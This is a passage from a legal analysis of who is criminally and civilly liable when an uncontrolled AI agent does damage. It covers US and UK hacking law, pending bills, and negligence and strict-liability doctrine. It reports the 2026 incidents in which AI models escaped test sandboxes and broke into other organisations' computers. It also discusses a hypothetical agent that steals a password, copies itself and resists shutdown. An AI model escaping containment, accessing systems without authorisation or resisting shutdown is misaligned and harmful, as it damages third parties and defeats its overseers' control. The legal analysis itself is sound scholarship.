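The Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside. Its judges reasoned that the CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and that the word refers to people and organisations. They called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", whatever its present abilities. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the passage. The user's own browser contacted Amazon's servers, and Perplexity's servers never did so directly, so the judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon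 and Perplexity had not.

The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. They feared that Amazon's theory could make criminals of ordinary people who use an AI browser. They confined the ruling to the facts before them, writing that they did not "establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI".

The ruling would help prosecutors show that the person who released an uncontrolled agent was responsible for accessing a computer. If the agent is only a tool, the releaser cannot escape by saying that the agent did the accessing. But the ruling does not settle whether the releaser intended that access. Someone who asks Comet to buy a kettle on Amazon knows that it will visit Amazon, whereas the releaser in the test case leaves the agent to choose where it goes.

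The facts also differ. The Assistant cannot operate independently and works through the browser of a user who has chosen a site and usually has an account there. An uncontrolled agent on a rented server contacts other computers with no user in between. Ropes & Gray thinks a system built this way might lead to a different result, and notes that the judges left open whether greater autonomy could change the analysis. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman adds that a software provider could become the legally relevant actor if it did enough to help its users, though nobody yet knows how much is enough.

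On 18 August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal (FindLaw, 2026), but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relied on contract law instead of hacking law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). On 1 December a federal judge narrowed the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

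Contract terms are useful to Amazon because Perplexity is a known company with a product to sell. They would be less useful if Amazon could not find the person who released the agent.

### Can prosecutors prove intention another way?

Prosecutors sometimes rely on the rule against deliberate ignorance, or wilful blindness. The Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) that the person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Alston & Bird suggests that the rule could matter where an organisation runs highly capable agents and avoids asking how they get their results.

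The wilful blindness rule fits a releaser who reads that nine in ten similar agents had broken into other people's servers, then turns off the activity logs to avoid finding out whether theirs does the same. It fits the releaser in the test case less well. That person believes only that the agent might commit a crime, which may be well short of the high probability the rule requires. They may also have given up control for some other reason, such as wanting the agent to be independent. Even where the rule applies, it substitutes only for knowledge, and the CFAA's damage offences require intention.

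American law has traditionally treated people as intending a result when they are practically certain that it will follow. For example, a man who burns his own shed knowing that his neighbour's will burn too is treated as intending to burn both. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, applies a similar test to AI. In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, he says that a defendant would have to be at least reckless, which he explains as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. That is closer to the Model Penal Code's definition of knowledge than to its definition of recklessness, so Calo's test is stricter than the word "reckless" suggests.

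Much would then depend on what earlier agents had done. If a releaser knew that 19 of the last 20 agents with the same model and instructions had broken into a computer, a jury could reasonably find that the releaser knew a break-in was practically certain. If only 3 had done so, the releaser took a 15 per cent risk, which may well be reckless but falls far short of practical certainty.

Even practical certainty might not satisfy the CFAA. The Senate committee that proposed the word "intentionally" in 1986 said that the act or result must be the person's "conscious objective". The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, used a similar test for damage in *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), a civil case about a flood of calls and e-mails. Someone who released an agent could argue that break-ins, however likely, were never the objective.

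A person who releases an agent may be harder to convict than one who keeps control of it, even if the release was more dangerous. An owner who reads in the logs that an agent has broken into a company, and then pays for another month of server time, gives prosecutors good evidence of intention. A releaser who threw away the passwords on the first day never sees the logs and never has to decide whether to keep the agent running.

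Federal law also punishes anyone who "willfully causes" another to do something that would be a crime if they did it themselves (18 U.S.C. § 2(b)). This rule covers an adult who sends a small child to take money from a shop, although the child is guilty of nothing. It might similarly let prosecutors convict a person who acts through an AI agent, which cannot itself be guilty. But the adult wants the money taken, and the word "willfully" makes the rule hard to use against someone who gave an agent a lawful goal and hoped it would not commit a crime.

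### People who only publish agent software

Aiding and abetting means helping another person commit a crime. It is of little use against someone who releases an agent, because the agent is not a person. It matters more for a publisher whose software someone else uses in an attack.

According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, someone who helps with a crime is liable only if they take a deliberate step to further it and want it to succeed. Knowing that some users will commit crimes is generally not enough. Two prosecutions show the difference. The managers of Backpage, a website full of prostitution advertisements, had staff edit the advertisements to hide what was for sale and coach customers on getting past the site's own moderators. A jury convicted three of them of crimes that required a similar intention. FedEx carried drugs for illegal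 online pharmacies despite repeated warnings from officials, but it treated the pharmacies like any other customer. The U.S. Department of Justice dropped its case against FedEx four days into the trial.

By this standard, a programmer who publishes a general-purpose agent faces little legal risk, even if a few users misuse it. One who adds a break-in module, advertises it on a criminal forum and helps buyers avoid detection looks much more like Backpage. Software designed to keep an agent running after its owner loses control falls between these cases. It has an obvious dangerous use, but resisting shutdown is not in itself an attack on anyone else's computer.

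Prosecutors have also signalled restraint. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then the acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, told a digital-asset industry audience that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". Just Security predicts that prosecutors will take the same approach to generative AI.

### The laboratory incidents of 2026

Four AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers. All four incidents happened during testing and none was a knowing release, but they led lawyers and officials to say how they would apply the CFAA when nobody had ordered the break-in.

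In early July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some of the usual safeguards reduced. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, describe the test environment as cut off from the internet except for one link through another company's software. On 9 July the models found a flaw in that software and got out. Two days later they broke into Hugging Face, where they carried out about 17,000 actions in under two days. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed some days later that its models were responsible.

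That disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. It found that several of its models had entered the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic blamed a configuration error that left some test environments connected to the internet, although it had told the models they had no internet access. Meta said a misconfiguration had let one of its models get online and hack another company, and Google made a similar disclosure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?*.

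Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, see a plausible case for reckless damage. They argue that a company may be consciously disregarding a known risk if it turns off the safeguards on a model skilled at hacking and gives it a route to the internet. The offence does include recklessness, but they do not explain how such a company would have intentionally entered the victim's computer. The two cases they cite do not help, because the entry in both was intentional. Morris meant his worm to enter other machines, and in *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), the carmaker deliberately sent a software update to its customers' cars, though it did not intend the damage.

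Former Justice Department officials are also divided. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, told the Associated Press that the department has laws it could use against a company that tests agents recklessly, and that it might choose to make an example of one. Kiran Raj, a former senior department official, thought it would be hard to attribute an agent's apparent intentions to the company running it.

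Calo doubts that a criminal case would succeed. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told the news agency AFP (in a report carried by The Straits Times) that courts are probably not ready to find criminal intent in anything that is not human. Both think civil suits are more likely to succeed. Calo adds that future defendants will find it harder to claim that an escape was unforeseeable, because escapes have begun to happen.

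Before July 2026, a releaser could sincerely have believed that an agent with an ordinary goal would never attack a stranger's server. That belief is now less credible, which makes recklessness easier to prove. But the releaser still is not certain that any particular agent will attack a server, especially if the agent is built on a weaker model and asked to earn money rather than to hack.

Officials have mostly spoken about people with criminal purposes. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, telling the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who uses AI to break into or damage computers. The order might make prosecution more likely for people whose conduct is already illegal, but as Alston & Bird notes, it does not expand the CFAA.

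At a September hearing, Senator Josh Hawley, who was investigating the incidents, questioned FBI Director Kash Patel. Patel said the bureau needed to pursue people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". He did not want to punish people who had lawfully made something that a criminal then altered and spread. Attorney General Todd Blanche said more broadly that his department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violated criminal law.

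By Patel's account, the FBI would prioritize the maker of an agent designed to attack hospitals, not the developer of an ordinary open-weight model. The releaser in the test case is harder to place, but seems to fall outside the group he described if they had no criminal purpose. Someone considering a release who heard him might reasonably conclude that they would not be a priority.

As of 24 September 2026, the FBI had not announced an investigation into any of the four companies. The head of Hugging Face had said on 31 July that the company would not take legal action for the time being. Legal commentators had offered many opinions on whether the CFAA applies to the incidents, but no court had ruled on the question.

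### Crimes that require only recklessness

Other criminal laws might also apply to an agent's actions. If an agent shut down a hospital's systems and a patient died, prosecutors might charge the releaser with a form of homicide, and recklessness is enough for some forms.

Just Security describes a Californian case, *People v. Knoller*, in which a woman's two large dogs killed a neighbour. She had been warned about the dogs repeatedly, and in about 30 earlier incidents they had threatened people or other dogs or been out of control. A jury convicted her of murder and involuntary manslaughter. The state's Supreme Court later explained that the murder charge required her to have known she was endangering someone's life, even if she did not want anyone to die.

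Makers of machines have fared better. An Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over a fire in one of its Pintos. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged the backup driver, who had been watching a video. An uncontrolled agent has no human supervisor, so the person who decided to run it without one would be an obvious suspect. But prosecutors would need evidence that the releaser knew of a danger to life, and general awareness that AI agents sometimes misbehave is much weaker evidence than 30 incidents with the same two dogs.

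### The UK Computer Misuse Act

British law relies less on intentional entry. Under section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence if they do an act in relation to a computer that they know is unauthorised, and either intend to impair a computer or are reckless about whether the act will impair one. Impairment includes hindering access to data, and it can be temporary. The person need not have any particular computer in mind. The maximum sentence is ten years.

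Parliament added section 3ZA in 2015 for the most serious cases. It covers unauthorised acts that cause, or create a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. Again, the person must know that the act is unauthorised, but they need only be reckless about the serious damage. The maximum sentence is usually 14 years in prison, but it is life for some damage to human welfare or national security. Someone who breaks into a water company's control system and leaves an agent there could be guilty even if the water supply is never interrupted.

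These offences fit an uncontrolled agent better than the CFAA does because prosecutors do not have to identify a computer that the releaser meant to enter, and because under both sections causing an act counts as doing it. Prosecutors could argue that the releaser caused the agent to log in to the small company's account and was reckless about the damage.

Prosecutors would still have to prove that the releaser knew the act was unauthorised, although recklessness is enough for the damage. The releaser had the host's permission to use the properly rented server when they started the agent, and they did not know about the agent's later use of the stolen password. If the host's terms of service banned unsupervised agents, a prosecutor might argue that the releaser lacked permission from the start. That argument is speculative, and accepting it would make the host's terms part of the criminal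 law.

British and American law treat someone who orders a break-in much the same way, but British law is stricter on publishers. Section 3A makes it an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, to supply an article, including a program, believing it is likely to be used in a computer crime. American prosecutors would generally have to show that the publisher wanted the crime to succeed. The British offence would still not cover a publisher who releases a general-purpose agent and expects most people to use it lawfully.

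## Should the release itself be a crime?

Under the CFAA, prosecutors must generally prove that a releaser meant to enter or damage someone else's computer. On 1 October 2026, US senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would change the CFAA. It could make a releaser guilty of a hacking offence without that intention, but mainly when the agent had already done damage. A law could go further and punish people for releasing a dangerous agent even if it never harmed anyone.

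### The AI Agent Accountability Act

According to MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, the bill would apply parts of the CFAA to operators who "knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes computer hacking damage or loss". Developers who knew, or had reason to know, that their agent could hack would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to build in reasonable safeguards against hacking. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to block operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offence.

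Published accounts of the bill differ on the mental state it requires of an operator. In MeriTalk's summary, "recklessly" describes how the agent causes the damage. Hawley applied the term to the user's conduct, writing in an op-ed quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* that the bill would "make users liable when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes criminal penalties for users who deploy an agent to commit crimes, which seems to require that the user act with purpose.

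The choice matters a great deal to the releaser in the test case, whose agent used a stolen password and cost a small company $30,000. The table compares the releaser with someone who orders a break-in and with the shopkeeper from the first section, in a hypothetical case where the shopkeeper's purchasing agent breaks into a supplier's server.

| What prosecutors would have to prove | Person who orders a break-in | Releaser in the test case | Shopkeeper |
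|---|---|---|---|
| The person deployed the agent to commit a crime | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| The person was reckless in deploying the agent | Guilty | Guilty if the known risk was substantial | Not guilty, because the risk never occurred to them |
| The person knowingly ran the agent, and the agent was reckless | Guilty | Guilty if a court accepts that an agent can be reckless | The same as the releaser |

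The word "run" could also be disputed, because a releaser who deleted the passwords months before the break-in might argue that they were no longer running the agent. Congress could rule out this argument by defining "operator" to include whoever started the agent.

### Can an AI agent be reckless?

Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and it is hard to say whether an AI agent is aware of anything. The Ninth Circuit has called Perplexity's shopping agent a tool, and people don't normally describe tools as reckless.

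LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* describes two ways to say that an agent broke the law. Under the first, the law places duties on the agent itself, even though it has no rights. Under the second, which LawAI calls "fictive", an agent has broken the law if a human who did the same thing would have broken it.

A court could extend the fictive approach to recklessness by imagining a human contractor in the agent's place. A jury would readily call a contractor reckless for logging in to a stranger's cloud account with a password he had found and starting several programs there, knowing that they might overload the website. If the agent had noted in its logs that its extra copies could slow the site down, prosecutors could argue that it was reckless too.

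It would be odd to send a person to prison because their agent wrote down a risk before acting. Two people could release identical agents with identical instructions, and both agents could crash a website, but only one agent might write down the risk first. Only that agent's owner would be guilty, although both owners knew and did the same things. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect record of how it reached a decision.

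The rule would do little for deterrence either, because nobody can tell at the time of release what the agent will later write in its logs. It would also expose the shopkeeper to a criminal conviction for ordinary carelessness, or for no fault at all. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports that experts at a congressional panel in October warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent did something unlawful. The same caution should apply to operators.

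Hawley's version of the rule is better because a jury would ask what the releaser knew. The releaser in the test case knew the agent might break the law and gave up the means to stop it. Removing such an obvious precaution makes the risk harder to justify. Prosecutors would still have to show that the risk was substantial, perhaps with evidence of what similar agents had done, but not that the releaser had the small company in mind.

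### The bill's prospects

The bill has not become law. Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) describes it as introduced, while Murphy's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, used the word "announced". On 9 November, *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, still discussed what would happen if the bill passed. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again.

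Murphy's party will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won a 56–44 Senate majority, which is still short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate on a bill. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. President Trump has also repeatedly rejected new AI regulation.

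Senators from both parties have sometimes accepted criminal penalties for AI companies. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved another of Hawley's bills, the GUARD Act. According to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from his office, the bill would punish companies for, among other things, chatbots that encourage children to harm themselves. Protecting children is probably easier to agree on than punishing people who abandon AI agents.

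### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a crime that would not depend on whether damage occurred. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would permanently prohibit anyone from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing artificial superintelligence. The term usually means a theoretical system that outperforms humans at most intellectual tasks. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the bill also covers any system that could plan and take steps to wipe out humanity or end human control.

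Certain company decision-makers, and individuals with no connection to a company, could face fines and up to 20 years in prison if they recklessly violated the law. Someone acting alone could therefore commit the offence, for example by obtaining a leaked model, reading credible test results suggesting that it meets the definition, and running it anyway. That person would have consciously risked deploying a banned system, and prosecutors could bring charges even if it had not hurt anyone.

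The bill would probably not cover the releaser in the test case. Their agent runs on an ordinary open-weight model, which may be able to steal a password but is nowhere near able to destroy humanity. The bill would also restrict some less powerful systems with dangerous capabilities, so this could change as open-weight models improve. The bill was still in committee when Tom's Guide reported on it.

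### Crimes of damage and crimes of danger

Criminal law already punishes some people for creating a danger, even if no harm results. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still committed a crime. If the driver kills a pedestrian, the state can bring a much more serious charge.

One argument for treating release in the same way is that the releaser has little influence over what happens next. Two people might release copies of the same agent. One copy runs out of money, while the other shuts down a hospital's computers. If only causing damage is a crime, the law punishes only the second person, although both took the same risk.

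A crime of danger could also deter people who expect their agents to do no harm, as several worm authors did. Suppose, with invented figures, that a releaser expects to gain $15,000 and sees a 10 per cent chance that the agent will do damage. If it does, the chance of conviction is 40 per cent, and the penalty is worth $200,000. When only damage is a crime, the expected penalty is

0.10 × 0.40 × $200,000 = $8,000,

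so the person releases the agent. Now suppose that release is itself a crime with the same penalty, and that prosecutors also convict 5 per cent of the people whose agents do no damage. The expected penalty rises by

0.90 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $9,000,

to $17,000, which is more than the gain. The person refrains.

But crimes of danger usually carry lighter penalties. If the penalty for a harmless release were only $100,000, the total would be $12,500 and the person would release the agent after all. The 5 per cent may also be too high, because a harmless release has no victim to report it.

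### Endangering another person

Some American states already have general endangerment crimes that prosecutors might try to use. Many of these laws draw on the Model Penal Code, though states often change its wording and penalties.

Section 211.2 of the Code makes it a misdemeanour, punishable by up to one year in prison, to recklessly do something that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". A man who drops bricks from a bridge onto a busy road commits this offence even if he misses every car.

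The section could apply to an AI agent before anyone gets hurt, but only if the releaser knew of a substantial risk to someone's life or body. An agent trying to earn money mostly threatens other people's property, so the releaser in the test case would probably not be guilty. The result might differ if the releaser had read that two earlier copies of the same agent had disabled hospital computers, because that would be evidence that they knew a third copy, started with no way to stop it, could endanger patients.

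The same section presumes recklessness and danger when someone knowingly points a firearm at another person, whether or not the one pointing it believed it was loaded. A similar presumption for uncontrolled agents would be harder to justify, because almost everyone knows what a gun can do, while agents range from harmless hobby projects to systems skilled at hacking. American courts also limit presumptions that relieve prosecutors of proving part of a crime.

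### Risking a catastrophe

Section 220.2 covers catastrophes caused by means such as explosion, fire, flood and the release of poison gas, or by "any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage". Someone who recklessly causes a catastrophe commits a felony with a maximum sentence of five years. Someone who uses one of these dangerous means and recklessly creates only a risk of catastrophe commits a misdemeanour. Pennsylvania treats even the risk as a felony, with a maximum of seven years.

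Prosecutors could argue that an agent designed to copy itself from server to server is a means of causing widespread damage. Unlike section 211.2, this section does not require physical danger to anyone. The defence would reply that every item on the list is a physical force or substance, and that courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering similar things. The rule of lenity, which helped Perplexity against Amazon, would favour the defence too.

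The argument would be strongest against someone who releases an agent able to break into thousands of computers and tells it to spread. It would be weak in the test case, where the damage was only one small company's broken website and the releaser had no particular reason to expect a catastrophe.

Section 220.2 also requires anyone whose act threatens to cause a catastrophe to take reasonable measures to prevent or limit it. A releaser who learned that their agent was attacking a power company could therefore commit a further offence by keeping quiet. Even if they could not stop the agent, they could warn the power company and the server host. Morris tried to send a warning of this kind in 1988.

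In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill that set out how much danger would justify a civil case. According to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the government could ask a federal court to block a model only if it posed "a foreseeable, imminent risk" of a disaster, meaning $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. AI safety advocates called the draft too weak, and Anthropic said it would reconsider the thresholds.

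A criminal law with the same thresholds would cover very few releasers. The word "imminent" would also be an obstacle, because an uncontrolled agent might earn money harmlessly for six months before it attacked anything. To cover agents like the one in the test case, a legislature would need to set a lower threshold and take later harm into account.

### Defining "uncontrolled"

People must be able to know in advance what a criminal law forbids, and "uncontrolled" is vague. A definition based on human supervision would cover far too many people. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told senators that agents now do so much work so quickly that people often cannot supervise them in detail. Companies use other AI systems to monitor them instead, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*.

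A definition based on the ability to stop the agent would be clearer. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill announced in July 2026, would require leading AI companies to build the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their powerful systems, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Criminal liability for releasing an agent could similarly depend on whether the person who started it kept a working way to stop it or gave one to someone who agreed to use it.

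The offence would need careful wording. If it required that nobody could stop the agent, the releaser in the test case might escape liability because the company renting out the server could switch it off. The offence should therefore depend on what the releaser arranged, not on what a stranger might be able to do. It should also exempt agents that stop by themselves. A student who leaves an agent collecting weather data on a server that expires on Monday has not created much of a problem, even if the student loses the password on Saturday.

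Some people would still find ways around the definition. For example, a releaser could keep a password with no intention of using it. A requirement to respond to complaints would help, but the law would then start to resemble a licensing system more than a simple crime.

### Would the law discourage useful research?

Researchers sometimes need to run agents without supervision to find out how the agents behave. A student who wanted to test whether an agent could copy itself might abandon the experiment if a mistake could lead to prison. Large companies can afford lawyers to tell them what is allowed, so criminal penalties would mainly deter independent researchers.

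The requirement of knowledge gives researchers some protection. A researcher who tests an agent on a sealed network, and sincerely believes it cannot get out, has not knowingly released it. The law could also exempt tests with reasonable containment. The Justice Department set a precedent in 2022 with its policy that prosecutors should not bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research, although a department can withdraw a policy more easily than Congress can repeal an exemption.

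The laboratory escapes of 2026 make the exemption harder to draft, because the companies involved also thought their tests were contained. A researcher who repeats a design that has already failed should not be able to rely on the exemption.

Others worry about slowing down the AI industry. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), a conservative commentary on Hawley's proposal, argues that heavy liability would hold back American companies competing with China. It compares the proposal to making carmakers pay when a robber escapes in one of their cars. This is an argument against punishing developers, and it doesn't excuse people who release agents, since they correspond to the robber in the comparison. A ban on abandoning agents would also be a small burden for most businesses because they want to keep control of theirs.

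### Is publishing code protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects some computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs on his website, and the Sixth Circuit held that the Constitution protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against a magazine publisher who had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was speech but allowed the government to regulate what it did.

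A law against releasing agents could mostly avoid this problem by covering only people who run them. Publishing the design of a self-copying agent communicates something to other programmers, but starting the agent on a rented server and deleting the password is conduct. That is true even if the releaser is making a political point, just as a person who burns down an office in protest can still be guilty of arson.

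The half of the AI Agent Accountability Act that covers developers is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge if it applies to people who publish models and agent software. Courts might protect an open-weight model's parameters less than source code, because the parameters are billions of numbers that explain nothing to a programmer who reads them. But the software that turns the model into an agent is ordinary source code, much like Junger's.

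### Proving what the releaser knew

At the September hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that hacking laws could be of limited use because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human perpetrators. A release offence would still require proof of a state of mind, but one that is easier to prove. Prosecutors would have to show that the releaser knew the agent would be beyond control, rather than that the releaser meant it to enter a particular computer.

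People often leave evidence of this kind. A server company's records might show that a customer paid for a year in advance and closed the only administrator account ten minutes after starting the agent. The customer might have asked a friend how to make the agent impossible to switch off, or announced online that it was now free. In the test case, giving up control would itself be good evidence that the releaser knew it was lost.

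Prosecutors would find it harder to prove that the releaser knew of the danger. A defendant could say they expected the agent to sell a few digital pictures, run out of money and stop. If the agent had no hacking tools and similar agents had always behaved well, a jury might believe this, perhaps rightly. Prosecutors would have a better case if the model came with a warning that it had broken into other computers during tests, and they could show that the defendant had read the warning.

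## Who has to pay when a released agent does damage?

In the test case, the agent's break-in cost a small company $30,000. If the company sued the releaser, it could probably prove carelessness easily. It might still recover nothing, because American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses caused by a stranger's carelessness.

### Proving negligence

To win a negligence claim, the company would have to prove that the releaser owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a foreseeable loss of a kind courts compensate. The company could win without proving that the releaser meant to enter anyone's computer.

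Courts often follow the Restatement of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of American case law. Under its general rule, people owe a duty of care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm. A driver owes this duty to pedestrians, and someone whose agent could switch off a hospital's computers would owe it to the patients. A company that stands to lose only money has a weaker claim to such a duty.

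To decide whether someone breached a duty, judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have avoided. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit reasoned that an owner who leaves a barge unattended is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that keeping the password and checking the agent's logs would cost the releaser $500 in time, and would prevent a 10 per cent chance of a $30,000 loss. P × L is $3,000, so a reasonable person would keep the password and check the logs.

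Breach is easier to prove against the releaser in the test case than against the shopkeeper who never looked at what the purchasing agent bought. The shopkeeper can argue that checking takes time, but the releaser already had a way to stop the agent and discarded it, so they can hardly argue that keeping it was too much trouble. If a legislature made such a release a crime, breach would be even easier to prove, because American courts often treat breaking a safety law as negligence in itself.

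The company must also show that the carelessness caused its loss. If the agent's copies crashed the website within five minutes at three in the morning, a releaser who still had the password would probably have been asleep and unable to stop them. If they ran for nine days, a weekly check would have prevented some of the loss. The company could avoid this difficulty by arguing that starting such an agent at all was careless.

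### Did the releaser have to foresee the break-in?

Defendants in negligence cases generally pay only for the types of harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen, but they can be liable even if nobody could have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. In the British case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him. Nobody could have predicted the explosion, but the boy won because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could reach them.

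*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), applies this distinction to AI. IMDA had gathered more than 20 lawyers, academics and officials to discuss the subject. One view in the group was that a company whose trading agent steals from other people's accounts might be liable even if it could not have foreseen the theft, because it could have foreseen that the agent would lose money through bad trades. This seems too generous to the victims, since bad trades mostly lose the company's own money rather than other people's.

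The company in the test case has a better argument. The releaser told an agent to keep running and knew that it might break the law to do so. An agent that needs a server and has no money might well take someone else's computing power, and the laboratory incidents of 2026 showed that agents can break into computers without being told to. The releaser did not have to foresee which company the agent would harm or where it would find the password.

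### The agent's own choice

The releaser could argue that the agent's choice to break in, not the release, caused the damage. Courts sometimes accept a similar argument about people. If a careless driver dents a parked car and a passer-by then sets fire to it, the driver has to pay for the dent but not for the fire, which lawyers call a superseding cause.

The argument that a later act excuses the defendant fails when the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A caretaker who leaves a block of flats unlocked overnight cannot avoid paying for a burglary by arguing that the burglar chose to steal. Running an agent with no means of stopping it is careless mainly because the agent might do something harmful, so its decision to act harmfully should not excuse the releaser. The argument is even weaker if courts treat the agent as a tool, as the Ninth Circuit did in Perplexity's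 case.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to individuals as well as companies. It does not make defendants automatically liable, since they can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault.

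The releaser in the test case could blame the company, whose employee left the password in public code. In most American states, a victim who was partly at fault receives less compensation. If a jury put 30 per cent of the fault on the company, it would receive $21,000 of its $30,000 claim.

### Losing money without losing property

The agent in the test case ran programs in a rented cloud account, on servers that belonged to the cloud provider, and did not damage anything the company owned. The company had to pay for the clean-up and perhaps lost some sales. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, meaning money lost without an injury to anyone or damage to the claimant's property.

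American courts usually refuse to award compensation for financial loss without injury or property damage in negligence cases between strangers, partly because a single accident can cost an almost unlimited number of people money. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a leak from a gas storage site drove thousands of families out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood, and local shops lost customers. The California Supreme Court held that the shops could not recover their lost income from the gas company in negligence.

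The company might therefore lose even if the releaser admitted everything. If the agent had instead switched off a pharmacy's refrigerators and spoiled $30,000 worth of vaccines, the pharmacy could recover their value, since the vaccines were its property. Deleted files are a harder case because courts disagree about whether data counts as property for this purpose.

Two other claims could avoid the rule, but both require intent. One is a civil claim under the CFAA. The other is trespass to chattels, which covers interference with someone's belongings. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court accepted that it can apply to computers if the interference damages them or impairs how they work. Crashing a website might qualify, but the releaser did not intend to interfere with it.

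Even a valid claim may not be worth bringing. Each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, so a company that spends $40,000 on lawyers to recover $30,000 loses $10,000 by suing. A releaser who knows this has less reason to fear a suit over small losses.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

The rock-blasting contractor in the first section had to pay without proof of fault because courts treat blasting as abnormally dangerous. Under the current Restatement, an activity falls into this category if it meets two conditions:

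- It creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.
- It is not in common use.

Many courts still use an older list of six factors, including how serious the harm is likely to be, whether the activity suits the place, and whether its value to the community outweighs the danger.

The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, argues for strict liability for companies that build the most capable AI models. He argues that victims will struggle to prove negligence because developers hold most of the evidence and nobody has settled what reasonable care means in training and containing such a model. Developers also cannot verify that a model will pursue the goals they intended. If careful developers cannot remove the danger, their work begins to resemble blasting, which is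 already subject to strict liability.

Weil has also argued that a court that accepts that advanced AI creates a significant risk of human extinction should treat training and deploying it as abnormally dangerous. He acknowledges that this would extend existing law considerably, since courts have not treated software development that way. Porcaro reaches a similar conclusion in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026). But Ryan Calo told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful.

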